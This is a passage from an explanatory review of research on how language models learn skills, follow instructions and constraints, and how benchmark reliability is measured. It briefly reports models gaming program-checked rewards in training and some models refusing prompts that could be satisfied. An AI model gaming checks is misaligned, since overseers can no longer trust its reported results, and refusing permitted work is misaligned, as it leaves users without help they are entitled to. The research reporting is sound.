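Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The frequency of a natural task is hard to measure because the same task can appear in many forms, so they added two artificial tasks that normal text is very unlikely to contain: comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock).

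Each example was a sequence of three tokens. The first two came from a set of 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, and the third was the answer. To get new comparisons right, a model had to work out a hidden order of the 100 tokens. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them reserved for testing. The frequency of examples ranged from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

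Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones could. They also did well on the reserved examples, so they had learned the rule and not just memorised the answers. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed "grokking", where a model first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. The models also had a higher loss on the task when the researchers supplied the same total number of comparison examples in larger, less frequent groups.

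They also looked for interference inside the models, using neurons that were important for the comparison task. For each batch, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction that would most improve the task. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In batches that contained the task, the similarity was about 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model.

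For ordinary text alone, the similarity was practically zero in the 1-billion-parameter model (0.00008 ± 0.02), so ordinary text had almost no effect along the task's direction. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 ± 0.09. That value varied widely from batch to batch, so unrelated text kept disturbing the parameters the task needed, even though a positive value on its own would mean that ordinary text happened to help.

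This is the best evidence so far that frequency affects what a language model of a given size can learn, because the researchers set the frequency themselves. It covers only two artificial tasks, and the largest model is tiny by the standards of 2026. Huang and colleagues did not vary the tasks' complexity in the language models, and they say their explanation is one of several that are probably all needed. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* mentions another explanation, from a group at MIT, based on how models fit more concepts into a network than it has dimensions.

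If the account is right, adding examples of a rare task may be a cheaper way to teach it than training a bigger model. The account would also help explain why models of the same size can have different skills when trained on different datasets.

### The domino model

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as rare as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas the quantization model implies that it would take about ten times as long. The network began to improve quickly on the rare task just as it finished learning the common one.

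Their explanation involves the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. In the simplest rule, the size of a change is proportional to the gradient, so a task with a tenth of the gradient takes about ten times as long to learn. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the changes so that small gradients can still produce large steps. An extreme version of Adam uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and changes every parameter by the same amount. Until the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient is larger and determines nearly all the signs. Its gradient then almost disappears, so the rare task determines the signs and gets full-sized steps. Each task therefore takes the same amount of time to learn, however rare it is. In simulations, Adam's behavior fell between those of the simplest rule and the sign-only rule.

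In the domino model, a network learns skills strictly one after another, from common to rare, and each takes equally long. The delays for rare skills are therefore much shorter than in the quantization model. If frequency falls as $1/k^2$, the tenth skill is a hundred times as rare as the first. The quantization model predicts that the tenth skill takes a hundred times as long to learn as the first, while in the domino model the network has finished learning it after ten times as long.

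The two models also predict different scaling exponents for data. In the domino model, the exponent for data equals the one for model size. If the model-size exponent is 0.34, the domino model predicts 0.34 for data, while the quantization model predicts about 0.25. The original fit to the Chinchilla models gave a data exponent of 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same experiments gave 0.37, so this evidence doesn't settle which model fits better.

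Measured learning times tend to fall between the two predictions. In the 500-subtask experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a subtask ten times as rare took about 6.5 times as long to learn. When Liu and colleagues repeated that kind of experiment with different Adam settings, the exponents for the best settings also tended to fall between the predictions.

The domino model probably overstates how easily networks learn very rare skills, because it assumes that every skill contributes a little to every update. A skill missing from most batches contributes nothing for long stretches, during which the network may forget it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with simple networks, the narrow ones failed to learn the rare tasks even with Adam. A better optimizer can help a network learn a skill sooner if the network has the capacity for it, but it doesn't increase that capacity.

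### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency can't explain every case. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three tasks that appeared equally often. In each task, the network had to say whether a set of bits contained an odd number of ones. The first task used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four. The network started to make progress on the four-bit task only after it had learned both two-bit tasks.

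To check whether the long task was simply harder, they replaced it with an equally long question about four other bits, for which the short tasks were no use. The network took much longer to learn the replacement, so it had apparently been building the answer to the original long task out of the two shorter ones. When Liu and colleagues simulated a chain of dependent skills, the skills were learned in the reverse of frequency order, starting with the rarest because the others needed it.

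Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two influences in one formula. The priority of a skill $q$ is

$$\omega_q(I) = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q(I)}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the skill, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard the skill is to learn for a network that already has the skills $I$. For example, computing the eighth power of a number is hard to learn from scratch, but much easier for a network that can already square numbers, since squaring three times gives the eighth power.

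When Minniti and colleagues used 64 tasks of equal difficulty, the network generally learned the more common ones sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time it took to learn. They then built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task could be worked out from its "parent". The network learned the parent first when the two were about equally common, but when the child was five times as common, it usually learned the child first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent. So even when one task seems to people to depend on another, a network may be able to learn it directly if the training data contains enough examples of it.

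The same study shows that a rare pattern can cause failures within a simple task. A transformer trained to write numbers as English words got 84.9 percent of a balanced test right, but only 61.7 percent of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The 300 training examples contained little evidence of how to handle these. When the researchers added a training signal based on a program for naming numbers, accuracy on numbers with internal zeros rose to 89.0 percent.

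None of this work tests natural language, where frequency and dependence are hard to separate. If a complex skill always uses a simpler one, the simpler one is needed at least as often, so both explanations predict that the simpler one is learned first. In real language models, composite tasks usually emerge no earlier than their parts, which is compatible with either explanation. The experiments with equal frequencies show that dependence can affect the order of learning on its own, but they don't show how much of the order in language models it accounts for.

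### Does training improve the weakest abilities first?

nost makes an argument that seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. The loss is convex, which here means that it penalises very low probabilities especially heavily. Raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 percent saves a full bit. Raising it from 90 to 91 percent saves about 0.016 bits. Training should therefore favour whatever the model does worst. On this view, a growing model becomes passable at everything as early as it can before it becomes excellent at anything, and each ability improves gradually, from working 10 percent of the time to working 11 percent.

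The evidence is mixed but somewhat favors nost's view that improvement is gradual, since the Pythia models' predictions of most individual tokens improved at several sizes. nost already knew of one exception in arithmetic, and later added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden improvement on two tasks at around 100 billion parameters. nost also no longer stands by every claim in the draft.

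The claim about the weakest abilities conflicts more directly with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose narrow networks keep improving at a common task while getting nothing right on a rare one. The conflict arises because nost leaves out how often the model makes a prediction and how many parameters it takes to improve it. Convexity describes how much a better prediction reduces the loss each time the model makes it, but the total reduction also depends on how often that happens.

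The two-task example shows where each view applies. If each task made up half the data, the first feature of each would have a utility of 0.5 and the second 0.125. A network of width 4 would keep two features of each task, and both tasks would improve together, much as nost describes. With a split of 95 to 5, the common task's features take the first four places. Because each further feature of a task is worth less, the rare task's first feature ranks ahead of the common task's fifth, but this doesn't fully make up for the difference in frequency.

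The OLMo experiments favour this frequency-weighted view. When the artificial tasks were rare enough, they stayed among the small models' worst abilities throughout training, even though predictions on these tasks had the most room for improvement.

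## How far have instruction-following and document structure come?

Because a pretrained model predicts documents, it often continues a request instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story requests. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one.

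### How post-training turned a predictor into an assistant

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They first used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by contractors. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scored the answers. It had been trained to predict how contractors would rank alternative answers.

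People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included sample requests and answers. The samples probably helped by making the task clear, as in nost's translation example.

Post-training the largest model, including both the supervised and reinforcement learning steps, took less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. This is strong evidence that post-training accounts for much of the gain in instruction-following. The comparison used prompts from OpenAI's customers, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so it doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one.

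InstructGPT also had a weakness that is still familiar. It did worse on requests that combined several explicit constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or that fixed the number of sentences in a summary.

### Instructions that a program can check

Human preference judgments mix many qualities and are expensive to collect. IFEval, a test from 2023, avoids both problems by using only instructions that a short program can check, such as "write more than 400 words". Its 541 prompts contain 834 instructions of 25 types.

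A per-instruction score counts each of the 834 instructions separately, while a per-prompt score counts a prompt only if the answer follows every instruction in it. The two scores differ even though most prompts contain only one or two instructions. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 77.6 percent per instruction and 70.2 percent per prompt.

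Scoring can also be strict or loose. Suppose a user asks for an answer entirely in lowercase, and the model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line, followed by the answer in lowercase. Strict scoring fails the response because of the capital S. Loose scoring also checks versions of the response with the first line, last line, or some font markings removed, so the response passes.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 2 billion parameters already scored over 80 percent on IFEval. By late 2026, leading models were close to the maximum. Developers had also been training on IFEval's own types of instruction, so these scores may overstate how early instruction-following improves with scale. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1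 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50 percent on it.

They also used reinforcement learning with program-checked constraints to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 81.1 to 92.2 percent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 percent on IFBench, whose constraints it had not seen. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One likely reason is that neither IFEval nor IFBench scores how well a model does the main task, a gap that *LIFT* (2026) links to models gaming their rewards in training. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a string of disconnected words about dessert could pass.

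A high IFEval score may also depend on the exact wording of the prompts. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a version of the benchmark by Dong and colleagues that gives a model credit for a task only if it handles several variants of it. GPT-5, the most robust model they tested, lost 18.3 percent of its original score, and the least robust lost 61.8 percent.

Sources disagree on whether IFBench is saturated too. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in June 2026 because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. Five weeks earlier, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, had argued that the test was not saturated and quoted an Artificial Analysis employee in support. At that time, Grok 4.20 led with 82.9 percent, GPT-5.5 had 75.9, and the leading Claude models scored between 54 and 59.

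Those scores are far apart, so IFBench did distinguish between developers. It didn't rank models by general ability, though, since Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the company's index. The best score has hardly changed since. Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3 percent. So the top models do cluster, but they still fail about one time in six.

### Valid structure and correct content

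Much language model output goes to other software, which needs it in a fixed format. The most common format is JSON, which labels each value, such as a "quantity" of 2. A schema lists the required labels and the type of value each one takes, and a program can check exactly whether the output matches. Software can also force a model to comply by blocking every token that would break the format, so a perfect validity score may be due more to the software than to the model.

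The best models barely need schema enforcement to produce valid output. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on restaurant orders, with and without schema enforcement. The strongest model's output was always valid either way, but only about 80 percent of its orders were correct. Weaker models often produced valid JSON that accepted orders they should have refused.

The gap between valid format and correct content is wider when the information comes from images or sound. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best accuracy on the values inside it was 83.0 percent for text, 67.2 percent for images and 23.7 percent for audio. With less common formats, even advanced models may produce malformed data, as *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026) notes.

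Layout follows the same pattern. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models. When given only one constraint, they produced an exact number of paragraphs practically every time, a bulleted list 99 percent of the time, and the requested code blocks 91 percent of the time. However, the code-block check tested only for the markers around the code, and across the whole study, 82 percent of the answers that passed it contained empty blocks.

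Length is harder for models to control than format. Before Pyatkin and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model extra training, it met 94 percent of IFEval's format constraints but only 69 percent of its length constraints. The training raised the length figure to 89 percent.

Long documents are even harder. LongGenBench, which Kutomanov also reviews, tests whether models can write documents of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with particular content at particular places. Qwen2-72B, an open model from 2024, wrote 94 percent of the required parts at the shorter length but met only 24 percent of the requirements tied to specific places. At the longer length it wrote 66 percent of the parts. About 45 percent of the long answers in the study degenerated into repetition. Current models are probably much better at this, so the figures are more useful for showing which ability develops first. A model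 can produce most of the sections in an outline well before it reliably puts the right content in them.

### How reliable are the judges?

No simple program can tell whether the ninth chapter of a report contradicts the second, or whether its tone suits the audience, so researchers use human readers or, more often, another language model as a judge. Human preferences are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted which of two answers a person would prefer only about 70 percent of the time for people whose rankings were not in the training data.

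In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same answers to three judge models, which decided whether each answer met criteria such as staying in character as a tour guide. Any two judges agreed on 94 to 96 percent of the criteria. But each judge passed about 90 percent of the criteria, and two judges passing that many at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

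The choice of judge changed a model's overall score by 7.1 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models. These judges are therefore good enough for comparing two models, but not for establishing that one of them is 95 percent reliable.

Judge models can also be far too lenient when an answer has many requirements. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov cites, models had to follow ten IFEval instructions at once. A program passed 21.3 percent of answers on all ten, while a judge model passed 65.7 percent. If failures were independent, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 86 and 96 percent on each instruction, so the judge would have to miss roughly seven in ten violations.

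### Many constraints at once

Suppose an answer has to meet ten constraints, and a model meets each of them 98 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that it meets all ten is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one answer in five breaks at least one constraint. To get all ten right in 98 percent of answers, the model would need a success rate of about 99.8 percent on each.

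Vasileva measured the decline directly, using between 1 and 12 constraints per prompt and 36 types of constraint, all checked by program. Averaged over the 15 models, the share of individual constraints met when a prompt contained $k$ of them was close to

$$q(k) = 0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

When given eight constraints, models met about 41 percent of them on average, but they met all eight in only 5.7 percent of answers. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

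Some kinds of constraint suffered much more than others.

| Constraint | Met when alone (%) | Met on average with 1 to 12 constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Bulleted list | 99 | 67 |
| No digits | 99 | 83 |
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Table | 94 | 64 |
| Avoid a given letter | 47 | 51 |

Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. This supports the simple multiplication above, but the multiplication doesn't work for averages over all models. If eight independent constraints were each met 41 percent of the time, all eight would be met in less than one answer in a thousand, far below the observed 5.7 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from pooling very different models, since GPT-5.5 met 80 percent of individual constraints overall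 and Kimi K2.6 met only 16 percent.

Some of the decline is also an artifact of the test. Several models hit the output token limit while still reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were refusals, although the prompts could be satisfied.

Xu and colleagues found the same kind of decline in conversations where users added constraints over several turns. They kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries. The 14 models passed 33.4 percent of tasks with one program-checked constraint, 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4 percent of all such tasks. These scores are much lower than the 98 percent in the worked example because the constraints came from IFBench and were hard even one at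 a time.

Size helped only a little. Among the Qwen3.5 models, going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the pass rate from 14.8 to 22.2 percent. Letting the 27-billion-parameter model reason before answering raised it to 37.6 percent but used roughly eight times as many tokens. Vasileva, however, found no benefit from telling models to plan first. These results are compatible if the models in her experiment already planned on their own, or if the benefit comes from checking a draft rather than planning it. Having models correct their own answers in a second pass did help somewhat, and it helped the weakest of the three models she tried it on the most.

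Real prompts for AI agents can contain dozens of rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once. With 80 rules, no model produced a perfect answer. If a model followed each rule 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 20 percent of its answers would be perfect. At 95 percent, fewer than 2 percent would be. A model could therefore follow the great majority of its rules and still score zero, and a single rule that it nearly always breaks would be enough to cause that score.

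None of these studies included the strongest models of December 2026, which could probably follow more constraints at once. But any model that is less than perfect on each constraint will still be less likely to satisfy all of them as their number grows.

Constraints can also make the answer itself worse. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports experiments that added self-evident constraints to problems in mathematics, question answering and code. Many strong models with 30 to 70 billion parameters kept only 65 to 85 percent of their original performance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also performed worse.

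### Prohibitions, old instructions and conflicts

In Vasileva's results, language models follow some prohibitions well and others badly, so the common claim that they are bad at being told what not to do is too general. Avoiding a given word held up better than any other constraint as more were added, and avoiding digits also did well. Avoiding a letter was hard even when it was the only constraint. This is probably because a model can avoid one word with a single choice whenever that word comes up, but a ban on the letter "e" affects almost every word it writes, and most tokens contain several letters.

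The evidence is mixed on whether models still follow instructions given many turns earlier. In Multi-IF, a test that Kutomanov reviews, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7 percent on the first turn to 70.7 percent on the third. But users in that test add a new requirement at each turn, so the model has more to do as well as more to remember. Xu and colleagues varied the number of constraints and the length of the conversation separately. Between four and ten turns, models followed instructions from the opening message as often as ones they had just received, so the problem was the number of constraints rather than the length of the conversation.

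Models may follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests conversations of 50 turns and counts a turn as successful only if the answer satisfies every constraint still in force. Kutomanov reports that accuracy fell by more than 11 percent over the conversation with a single constraint, and by more than 40 percent when users introduced several one after another. The single-constraint result is better evidence of forgetting because the number of constraints doesn't change. But the researchers used a sliding window when a conversation exceeded a model's input limit, so some models may no longer have seen the original instruction. Repeating the instructions may help. In an older test with up to 20 turns, putting all the instructions at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points.

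When two instructions contradict each other, models are surprisingly consistent about which one they break. Vasileva told models to avoid the letter "e" and to include the word "telephone". They included the word 73 percent of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement about the sum of the numbers in the text, they obeyed the ban 91 percent of the time and never met the requirement. A user who doesn't notice the contradiction may therefore see the same instruction broken every time.

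An instruction can also conflict with a model's default behavior. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 versions of leading models as coding agents and looked separately at rules that created this conflict, such as a ban on code comments when the model normally writes them. All 12 scored lower on these rules than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Users have the most reason to write down these rules, since a model would usually follow the others without being told.

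## How can a model that scores 98% still be unreliable on easy questions?

A model with a high average score can still be unreliable in two ways. It may occasionally miss a question it usually gets right, or it may answer one version of a question correctly every time but always fail on a near copy. Telling these apart requires testing several versions of each question, each more than once.

### Four correct answers in a row

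Most published scores are pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly when it tries each one once. When the model tries each question k times, pass@k is the share it answers correctly at least once, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly every time. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

Suppose two models each average 97 percent on 1,000 questions. Model A has a 3 percent chance of failing each attempt at any question. Model B always gets the same 970 right and the same 30 wrong. Model A's chance of four correct answers in a row is $0.97^4 \approx 0.885$.

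| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | Over 99.999% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |

These models have the same average score, and which one is better depends on the job. If a program can check each answer, Model A is better, because a retry nearly always fixes the error. Taking the majority of three answers also cuts its error rate from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent. Neither method helps Model B, but a company that runs the same 970 jobs every night, all of which Model B gets right, would much prefer it.

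In practice, researchers don't know a model's true chance of success on a question. They sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often $k$ attempts picked from those $n$ would include at least one success, or only successes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83 percent. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers drawn from those six is correct, is 100 percent, but its pass^4, the chance that all four are correct, is only 5/15, or 33 percent.

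### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. The test comes from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, and its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. In one question, the model has to count the mugs without steam at the front of a picture of coffee mugs. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Many of the questions use only text, such as reordering a string or following a simple rule.

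The researchers started from model failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new "seed" prompts that each tested one basic skill. Reviewers had to agree that a seed was simple, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also tried each seed four times, and at least one attempt had to fail. The researchers then wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, order or layout but keeping the task the same. Each variant also had to make at least one model fail, and by then the panel had grown to seven models.

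This gave 315 families of five prompts. Four people tried each seed without calculators, search or AI, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its seed, which removed 64 families. An audit then removed another 115 for ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Dropping one variant from each remaining family left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image.

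Eighteen models answered each prompt six times without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. The main measure, family pass^4, is the chance of getting all 16 answers right when drawing four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family:

$$\text{family pass}^4=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers out of six on prompt $j$, and the published score is the average over all 136 families. A single miss can lower a family's score sharply. If a model gets three prompts right all six times and misses the fourth once, it is correct on 23 of 24 attempts, but its family pass^4 is 33 percent. A second miss on the same prompt lowers it to 7 percent, and a third to zero.

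| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) | Family pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
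| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models score 96 to 98 percent on single attempts. They reach 100 percent on family pass@4, which requires only one correct answer among the 16, but average 85.8 percent on family pass^4. The margin of error is about 4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5 to 6 for the next four, so their order is uncertain. Refusals partly explain the lower Claude scores. Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 4.4 points if its refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

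GPT-6.2 Astra behaves almost exactly like Model B. If its errors were spread evenly over all prompts, its pass^4 would be about 91.5 percent. It is actually 97.5 percent, so the model fails on nearly the same 2 percent of prompts every time. Those prompts are scattered over different families, which is why the family score falls to 92.4. Repeating a failed prompt would rarely help with this model, and the risk is that it will solve one version of a task and fail a similar one. The weaker models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

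Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying ability. The 100 percent score on family pass@4 is weak support, because a model could fail three of the four prompts every time and still get full marks. The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. Failures on different prompts were also only weakly related. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5 percent, and it would have been 77.4 percent if they had been unrelated.

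Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. Some detail of that prompt probably caused the failures, so switching to another company's model may help less than a user would hope.

### Extra reasoning helps much more with text than with images

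About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one arrived at 72 percent for visual errors. Visual errors would be common anyway because 58 percent of the prompts include an image, but the models also do worse on those prompts. The top nine models score between 83 and 97 percent on text-only families and between 64 and 89 percent on families with images. Many of the wrong answers were close, including 173 of the 303 counting errors, which were off by one or had a single wrong element.

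People and models find different questions hard. Human raters were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on those about mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the reverse order. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. How easy a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will do it.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models with less test-time reasoning. These are family pass^4 scores at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

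| Model | Mathematics and rule-following (%) | Vision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |

The higher setting added an average of 28.5 points on following constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects across the 18 models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an exception, gaining almost 20 points on vision. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's apparent loss is hard to interpret because its vision scores are uncertain by about 13 points either way.

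A likely explanation is that a model can use extra reasoning to recount letters or check a rule, but if it has misread a picture, it keeps reasoning from the same misreading. The models in this test had no tool for enlarging part of an image. A little reasoning still helped Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 14.9 percent on vision with no reasoning, 30.5 percent with a small amount and 29.2 percent with a large amount.

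### The questions are not typical easy questions

The scores do not give the error rate on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had failed. Five models each tried a seed prompt four times, and the seed stayed in if any of the 20 attempts failed. A seed that every model failed 5 percent of the time had a 64 percent chance of being kept, while one that they failed one time in a thousand had a 2 percent chance. The test therefore contains almost no easy questions that models nearly always get right, although these are probably most of the easy questions that people ask. When the researchers cut each family to four prompts, they also usually dropped the variant that models passed most often, unless the audit had flagged another one.

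The error rate on everyday easy questions is almost certainly lower than these scores suggest, because each new prompt had to catch out a panel of models. The paper doesn't report how many candidate prompts the panel answered perfectly, so readers can't work out how much lower. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they weren't on those panels. But the researchers did use answers from models they evaluated when they audited the prompts and chose which variants to drop, and a developer's new model probably shares some weaknesses with the old one that was on the panel.

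The comparison with humans is also less damning for the models than the test's name implies. A single rater answered 90.8 percent of the final seeds correctly, which is below the pass@1 of 12 of the 18 models. If a person had an independent 90.8 percent chance of answering each prompt correctly, they would get 16 in a row right about 21 percent of the time. The researchers did not give people repeated attempts or show them the variants, so the real figure is unknown.

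Comparisons between models are more reliable if neither model was on the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on it, scored 87.2 percent on pass@1 and 54.2 percent on family pass^4. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 and 92.4 percent, so the error rate on single attempts fell to about a sixth. These failures are quickly becoming rarer from one generation to the next, though size is only one of the things that changed. Six attempts per prompt can't show much about failures that happen once in ten thousand tries, so studying those requires other methods.

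### Wrong answer keys put a ceiling on the score

Models are scored against answer keys, and answer keys contain mistakes. If 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98 percent, and a model that errs on 1 percent of questions scores about 97 percent. The second model appears to make one and a half times as many errors as the first, even though the first makes none.

Repeated attempts don't reveal wrong answer keys, because a model that always answers correctly will fail a wrongly keyed question every time, like Model B. Grouping prompts into families makes the distortion larger. If 2 percent of keys were wrong and the affected prompts were spread randomly across families, a perfect model would score about $0.98^4$, or 92 percent, on family pass^4, which is very close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

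Mistakes in the answer key don't necessarily explain its score. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures of all 18 models, and it flagged only 3 percent of the wrong answers, about 170, as possibly correct. If these were spread evenly, each model would have about nine. That would be a negligible share of a weak model's errors but roughly one in eight of the 73 or so made by GPT-6.2 Astra. Mistakes in the key may therefore account for a larger share of the errors as models improve.

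Keeping only the questions that models fail makes this worse. Guo (2026) measured the effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. Two groups of people had independently relabelled these images, so Guo could check the original labels.

| Images kept | Share with a wrong label (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1 |
| Those that one older classifier gets wrong | 28 |
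| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 61 |

Each time a filter halved the number of surviving images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. Careful review afterwards seems to help. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images after the filtering, and about 10 percent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32 percent of the images that come from ImageNet have wrong labels.

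The audit of Humanity's First Exam is consistent with this, since it removed 115 of 251 families even though most raters had agreed with the key on each seed. The final test is presumably much cleaner than the original collection. But the raters saw only the seeds, which are a quarter of the prompts, and model judges are a weak substitute for human raters. In Guo's study, two vision-language models found wrong labels on only 4 percent of ImageNet-A's images and missed most of the errors that a human annotator found.

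In text benchmarks, the grading can be as faulty as the answer key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, only 4 of 152 cases were real errors by the model. In one of the others, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the automatic grader gave it zero because the key had the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

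After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0 to 87.2 percent on a test of condensed matter theory. The first gain is probably overstated, because for that benchmark Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They removed the defective ones, leaving 116 of 202 questions, but would have kept any defective question on which the model happened to match the answer key.

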